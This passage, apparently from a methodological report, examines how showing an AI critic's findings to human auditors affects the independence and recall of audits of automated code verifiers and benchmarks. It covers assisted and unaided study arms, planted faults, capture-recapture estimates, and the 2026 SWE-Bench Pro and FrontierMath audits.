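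This affects how much a late critique could add to an audit. In the worked example on independence, the critic flags 90 of the 420 false passes, and an unaided first pass finds 45 of those 90. If the auditor then accepts 95% of the critic's flags, total recall on false passes rises from 50% to about 60%. If the auditor responds to only 5% of the 45 new flags, the critique helps catch only about two more false passes. Auditors will probably respond more often than the radiologists did, because they can test a claim about `/safedir_private`, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, but nobody seems to have measured how often auditors respond.

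Other experiments don't show a large advantage for either order. Fogliato and colleagues summarise three earlier ones with lay participants. In the first, people predicted slightly better when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The second found no difference, and in the third, people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians received an AI's opinion first, received it second, or used conventional resources. Compared with conventional resources, diagnostic scores were 9.9 points higher with the AI first and 6.8 points higher with it second. The 3-point difference wasn't significant (p = 0.22). An overall score can also hide how people did when the AI was wrong, and an audit's independence depends on those cases.

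### What each order costs in time

Auditors take about as long to check a critique's claims before doing their own search as after it. Showing the critique first therefore saves time mainly when auditors search less than they would have alone.

Less searching isn't always harmful. In a British lung-screening trial (*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*), four radiologists read scans either alone or with marks from trained radiographers. With the marks, the radiologists' mean sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% and reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes per case, but false alarms nearly doubled. These totals don't separate nodules the radiographers had marked from those they had missed. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, AI support cut reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers with the AI recalled fewer healthy women (specificity rose by 28%) but missed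 more cancers (sensitivity fell by 7%).

Radiologists call help shown during the reading "concurrent" and help shown afterwards a "second reader". *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found concurrent help faster, with minimally poorer performance. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled the available times for finding lung nodules. A second reader added about 78 seconds (three studies) to cases that took roughly two to four minutes unaided, and concurrent help saved about 11 seconds (two studies). Neither result was statistically significant, and with so few studies the sizes are very uncertain.

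In the running case, reading the 100 solutions unaided takes 83 hours at 50 minutes each. Checking the critic's 40 claims at 15 minutes each would add 10 hours.

| When the auditor sees the critique | Time for 100 solutions | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 83 hours | The whole audit |
| After a recorded first pass | Up to 93 hours | The first pass |
| On request | Depends on how often auditors ask | Only what they wrote before asking |
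| Before the search | 93 hours with a full search, less if they search less | None |

"Independent" here means free of the critique's influence. Auditors who haven't seen the critique may still share some of the verifier's blind spots. The second row has "up to" because auditors can quickly dismiss a claim that repeats something they have already found.

A developer who only wants to find faults to repair could reasonably show the critique first and accept a shorter search. For a developer who also wants an error rate, having both an unaided record and the critic's findings is worth the 10 extra hours on top of 83.

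### When a first pass is really independent

The first pass has to be locked before the critique appears. Suppose the auditor in the worked example finds 210 of the 420 false passes alone, including 45 of the 90 that the critic flags, and can then edit the same form. After reading the critique, the auditor accepts 95% of its flags, or about 86, but withdraws a fifth of the other 165 findings because the critic didn't mention them, leaving 132. The form now contains 218 false passes, which is so close to 210 that nobody could tell from the total that the critique had changed a large part of the list.

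Locking means the software stores the auditor's verdict and list of faults, with the time, before revealing the critique. The auditor can still change the final verdict in a separate record. The developer has to decide whether the auditor can withdraw faults in this second record or only add them. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* compared the two rules. When readers could only add findings after seeing the computer's marks, sensitivity rose from 65% to 69% and specificity fell from 79% to 76%. When they could also withdraw findings, sensitivity was 66% and specificity 80%. None of these changes was significant, but their direction makes sense. Allowing only additions may suit an audit that looks for faults to repair, as long as somebody confirms each fault before changing the verifier.

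A locked first pass can still be a poor record if the auditor searched less carefully because they expected help. Alberdi and colleagues conjectured that mammogram readers do this, but it appears that no one has tested it directly. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups, even though one group had to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Answering first may add no time, or the radiologists who answered first may have looked less carefully because they expected to see the AI's answer afterward. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group that expected to work without help.

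The harm this does depends on which faults the auditor stops finding. If recall drops from 50% to 40% for both model-easy and model-hard faults, a developer who measures recall under the same conditions can divide the observed false-pass rate by 40% and still get the right answer, 4.5%. The harm is greater if auditors give up sooner on difficult code. Suppose they still find 50% of model-easy faults but only 30% of model-hard ones. If they then find 42% of faults in general but only 33% of false passes, dividing by 42% gives an estimate of 3.5% instead of 4.5%. The first pass would no longer be independent of the verifier, even though no auditor had seen a critique before locking it.

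Researchers could test the conjecture by telling only half of a group of auditors that a critique will follow. They would plant faults in the code, lock everyone's first pass and compare how many faults each half found. Until then, developers can give auditors reasons to search properly. They could pay for confirmed faults in the first pass, which the bonus results suggest would help on harder items. They could also show critiques for only some solutions, chosen at random after the lock, so that auditors can't count on having one.

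Critiques of earlier solutions can also influence an auditor's first pass on later ones, by reminding the auditor of a kind of mistake or teaching them to rely on the critic. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study saw the AI's output after every image, so from the second image onwards they had some experience of what it tended to flag. The strictest approach is to lock the first pass for the whole batch before showing any critiques.

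That takes more time, because auditors have to return to code they read days ago. One programmer at WirelessCar estimated that even a three-minute switch between tasks loses 20 minutes. If the critic's 40 claims concerned 30 of the 100 solutions, returning to them would add 10 hours at that rate. Auditors may also find new faults on the second reading just because they are looking again. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* raises this possibility about its own design, but doesn't expect a large effect. To find out how much the critique itself adds, the developer would need some auditors to take the second look without a critique.

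## Measuring how far critiques have shaped an audit

Having auditors do part of an audit without critiques is the most direct way to learn how critiques affected it. A developer can also plant faults, or compare auditors' findings before and after they read the critique.

### An assisted arm and an unaided arm

The developer draws passed solutions at random, then assigns each one at random to an assisted arm, where the auditor reads a critique, or to an unaided arm. Random assignment gives the two arms about the same share of faulty solutions, even though nobody knows what that share is. If auditors find fewer confirmed false passes in the assisted arm than in the unaided arm, and the difference is larger than chance can explain, the critiques lowered the auditors' recall.

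Each arm should have different auditors, because someone who has read fifty critiques may search differently even when the next solution comes without one. The developer should also assign auditors to the arms at random, or a difference in skill could look like an effect of the critiques.

The comparison can't detect faults that auditors in both arms miss. If auditors share the verifier's blind spots, the two arms can produce equal counts even though auditors in each miss most of the false passes. Comparing the arms therefore measures the effect of the critique but can't establish that either arm is independent of the verifier.

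They also need many solutions. In the worked example on independence, the unaided auditor finds 210 false passes among 9,420 passes and the assisted auditor finds about 185. With 500 passes in each arm, the unaided auditor would find roughly 11 and the assisted auditor roughly 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 44,000 passes in each arm, several times more than the verifier produced.

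The difference is small because two larger effects nearly cancel. The critique adds about 40 findings among the false passes it names and removes 66 among the rest. A developer can separate these effects by also running the critic on the unaided arm, without showing anyone its output, and sorting the findings in both arms by whether the critic named them. For every 9,420 passes, the unaided auditor finds 165 unnamed false passes and the assisted auditor finds 99. Recall on unnamed false passes has therefore fallen to 60% of its unaided level, a ratio the developer can calculate without knowing how many such passes there are.

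Detecting that fall takes about 4,400 passes in each arm. That is a tenth as many, but reading them all at 50 minutes each would still take more than 7,000 hours. A smaller unaided arm is worth having anyway, because it gives an estimate of the verifier's error rate that no critique has influenced.

### Planted faults that the critic misses

Most of those hours would be spent reading sound solutions. Planting faults avoids this. Programmers edit a fault into each of a set of solutions believed to be sound, and keep only the altered solutions that still pass the verifier. The developer runs the critic on these and selects the ones where its critique doesn't identify the fault. The selected solutions are added to the ordinary sample and split at random between the arms, and auditors in the assisted arm see the critique that missed the fault.

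Suppose each arm gets 100 such faults, and auditors find 50% of them unaided and 30% with the critique. The loss is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 7 to 33 points. That is good evidence that the critique reduces search, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain. In the worked example, an auditor with the critique finds fewer false passes overall once the loss on unflagged faults exceeds about 12 points. The interval includes 12, so this test couldn't show whether the critique does more harm than good. With 400 faults in each arm and the same detection rates, the interval would be about 13 to 27, which excludes 12.

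The calculation assumes that all results are independent, but results from the same auditor tend to be similar. If each arm has ten auditors who handle ten faults each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same auditor, the interval widens to about 2 to 38 points.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the planted faults. Whether the same loss applies to natural faults is a separate matter, and there are several reasons it might not:

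- People plant the faults they can think of. CriticGPT's inserted bugs, for example, were harder to find and more severe than ChatGPT's own.
- A planted fault is usually a small edit to a working program, while a natural one may come from a misreading of the task that affects the whole design.
- Edits can leave traces. If a programmer replaces `commonpath` with `startswith()` but leaves a comment about comparing whole directory names, the contradiction gives the fault away.
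- Auditors who know that some solutions contain planted faults may search harder than they normally would.

Auditors in the assisted arm might also notice that solutions with unhelpful critiques keep turning out to be faulty. To prevent this, the developer can add some planted faults that the critic does catch, and wait until the audit ends to tell auditors how they did.

The developer could also use natural faults that the critic misses but an earlier unaided audit confirmed. These would avoid the problems with editing, but they may be easier to find than the faults that remain, because somebody has already found them. If the critique causes a similar loss on both planted and natural faults, the developer has more reason to expect it elsewhere. With either kind of fault, the developer has to remove the test items before calculating the verifier's error rate.

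### Findings before and after the critique

When auditors lock a first pass so that the critique can't influence it, the developer can compare that list with the final one. In the running case, an auditor finds 10 of the 15 faults alone. The critic names 12 faults, 8 of which the auditor already has. After reading the critique, the auditor's list might change like this:

| Finding | On the locked list? | On the final list? | Real fault? | Number |
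|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Withdrawn | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Added | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Wrongly accepted | No | Yes | No | 2 |

The final list has 14 entries, which is close to the true number of faults, but only 12 of them are real. The auditor has also dropped a real fault, perhaps because the critic didn't mention it. An auditor may correctly drop a spurious finding of their own, though, so somebody has to check the withdrawn findings as well as the new ones.

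This comparison measures how auditors changed their decisions after reading a critique, without needing a second group. It can't measure steering, because auditors finished their main search before they saw the critique. An auditor who never withdraws anything might still have searched much less if the critique had come first. The developer can partly separate the critique's effect from the effect of a second look by checking whether each added finding matches one of the critic's claims. Additions that match no claim came from looking again or from being reminded of a kind of mistake.

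### Capture-recapture

Faults that nobody reports don't appear in the comparison of arms or in the before-and-after lists. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total number of faults, including unreported ones, from the overlap between two searches.

Suppose an auditor and a critic search the same solutions separately. The auditor finds 20 real faults, the critic finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The critic found 10 of the auditor's 20, which suggests that its recall is 50%. If so, its 15 faults are half of the total, and the total is 30. In general,

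$$\hat N = \frac{n_A \, n_C}{m}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_C$ are the numbers that the auditor and the critic found, and $m$ is the number they have in common. Together they found 25 different faults, so the estimate implies that five remain. With counts this small it has a standard error of about 3.4, so it can't distinguish five remaining faults from none.

The estimate assumes that a fault's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. Shared blind spots break this assumption. The faults on the auditor's list are then easier for the critic than faults in general, so the overlap exaggerates the critic's recall and the estimated total is too low. For $N$ faults, with average catch rates $\bar a$ and $\bar c$, the estimate comes out at roughly

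$$N \times \frac{\bar a \, \bar c}{\bar a \, \bar c + \operatorname{cov}(a, c)}$$

The worked example has 420 false passes. In the version where people also find model-hard faults harder, an unaided auditor finds 60% of the model-easy faults and 35% of the rest. The auditor finds 162 faults, the critic finds 90, and 45 are on both lists. The estimate is 324, nearly a quarter too low. Another 100 faults that neither could ever find would not change the counts or the estimate.

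False claims can raise the estimate instead. If the critic adds five false claims to its 15 findings, the calculation becomes 20 × 20 / 10, and the estimate rises from 30 to 40. The developer therefore has to confirm every finding before counting it, and decide when two descriptions refer to the same fault.

The calculation is meaningless if the auditor read the critique first, because the overlap then measures how readily the auditor accepted the critic's claims. If the auditor accepts all of them, $m = n_C$ and the formula returns $n_A$, the auditor's own count, which would imply that the audit had missed nothing. In the main version of the worked example, where the assisted auditor accepts 95% of the correct flags, the formula gives 194 false passes instead of 420.

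### Settling disputed claims

All of these measurements depend on knowing which findings are real. If a developer asks the critic to settle a dispute over a finding, the critic gets a second chance to persuade people and will probably repeat any earlier mistake. Using a different model doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty reference answer.

Running the code is the best way to settle a dispute about what a program does, but it doesn't always settle whether the behaviour is a fault. A test can show that the file-path function follows a link out of `/safedir`, but somebody has to decide whether the task forbade that. The developer should write down the rules for such decisions before finding out which arm they favour.

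Other disputes need a new expert who hasn't read the critique and doesn't know who raised the claim or what the verifier decided. The developer should rewrite the claims in a common style, because a critic's wording is easy to recognise. For example, the expert can investigate "Can this function return a file from outside `/safedir`?" without seeing the critic's argument. Adding a few claims that are known to be false would show how often the expert accepts false claims.

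The expert should also examine some solutions that every auditor passed, because an expert who sees only disputed cases will resolve the auditors' disagreements but miss the mistakes they share.

Some claims will stay unresolved. Suppose the assisted arm has 12 confirmed false passes and 4 unresolved claims, and the unaided arm has 14 confirmed and 1 unresolved. The totals are 12 to 16 for the assisted arm and 14 to 15 for the unaided arm, so which arm found more depends on the unresolved claims. The developer should report both ends of each range.

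### Two benchmark audits from 2026

No published audit of a training verifier seems to include these measurements. But benchmarks also rely on automated checks, and two organisations published benchmark audits in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, in June, and OpenAI released its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July. Both audits examined tasks, so a fault means a defect in the task or in how a program marks it.

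| | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Did models propose suspected faults? | Yes | Yes |
| What did human checkers see first? | The problem, the tests and the reference solution | Not stated |
| Was there an unaided arm? | None described | None described |
| Did people review unflagged items? | None described | Not stated |
| Are first-pass results published? | No | No |

At OpenAI, Codex-based agents that could access the code and run tests investigated the 286 tasks the automated filter had flagged, while engineers reviewed the same tasks. The engineers rightly formed their own judgements before consulting the pipeline's analysis. But they assigned their labels and severity ratings afterwards, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it recorded the earlier judgements. Without a record of them, nobody can tell how often the analysis led an engineer to add or withdraw a fault.

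The engineers judged more tasks broken than the agents did and named weak test coverage as the main problem more than twice as often, so they evidently didn't just copy the agents. Their categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, but that figure doesn't separate the agents' influence from cases where both reviews correctly found the same defect.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. "Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, though their final count still left out 37 of them, perhaps because the problems were minor. The filter may have been extremely precise, or the engineers may have looked for something wrong because they assumed every task they received was suspect. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations.

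It would also have shown what the filter missed. OpenAI's pipeline used traces of failed attempts, among other evidence. Overly strict tests reject good solutions and so produce these traces, but weak tests let incomplete fixes pass and leave no failure to investigate. The filter may therefore have been worst at finding weak tests, which cause false passes. OpenAI could check by having engineers review a random sample of 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks without seeing any model's analysis. If they found none broken, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of broken tasks would be about 3%, or 13 of the 445.

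Capture-recapture isn't suitable for the two counts of broken tasks, 200 and 249. The engineers could read the pipeline's analysis, so the two reviews weren't independent. Both reviews also covered only the tasks that the filter had selected, so their overlap gives no information about the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's report of an audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That audit looked for ambiguous tasks and tests that were too narrow, so it doesn't show how many of the other 445 tasks have weak tests.

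FrontierMath's verifier is a program that compares a submitted answer with the problem author's. Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

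A third of 350 is about 117, so Epoch changed around 30 more problems than expected from the May figure. People may have found errors that the models missed, which would be a good sign, but the AI-assisted review may also have kept producing flags after the announcement. Epoch doesn't report how many flags the human checkers rejected or which model raised them.

Earlier human checks had found far fewer errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch later put the known, uncorrected errors at 2% and allowed for 10% to be cautious. If the early problems contained errors as often as the later audit found, the second reviewers caught about one in eight of the flawed problems they checked.

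That comparison can't replace an unaided arm, because the benchmark had grown by 2026 and the reviewers may have applied a different standard. It still suggests that the models' help was valuable for repair. A mathematician may need days to solve one of these problems from scratch, but much less time to check a step a model has flagged.

The 42% is weaker evidence of how many errors remain. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models' scores rose across the board on the corrected version, as one would expect if the old answer keys had often rejected correct work. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists an earlier fix to one such problem, where several models had been giving the right answer to a question that Epoch had misstated. Disagreements between the models and the answer key are an obvious place to look for such errors. But if a model makes the same mistake as the problem's author,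 its answer matches the key, and the program passes a wrong answer. Epoch could look for these cases by asking mathematicians to solve a random sample of the 203 unchanged problems without seeing the key or any model's work. The sample would have to be small, because each problem would take several hours or days.

### What an audit report has to state

Readers can judge an audit's independence only if the report describes how the auditors worked as well as what they found. If it leaves out one of the following facts, a careful reader should assume the less favourable answer:

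- **Selection.** How many items the verifier passed, how the developer chose the ones people read, and whether a model took part in that choice. If a filter removed items, the report should say whether anyone sampled them.
- **Links between critic and verifier.** Which models and versions filled each role, whether they shared a reference answer or task description, whether the critic saw the verdict, and who or what labelled its training data.
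- **Order.** What auditors saw before their first recorded judgement, whether they could change it later, and whether they knew that a critique would follow or that a model had flagged the item.
- **Arms.** How the developer assigned items and people to each arm, how long they spent, and how many confirmed false passes each arm found. If there was no unaided arm, the report should say so.
- **Changes after the critique.** How many findings auditors kept, added, withdrew and wrongly accepted.
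- **Planted faults.** Who wrote them, how the developer established that the critic missed them, and the detection rate in each arm with its interval.
- **Disputes.** Who settled them, what those people had already seen, and how many claims remain unresolved.
- **Correction.** The error rate as the auditors reported it, any corrected rate, and the faults on which the developer measured the recall used for the correction. A recall measured on faults in general doesn't justify a correction for false passes.
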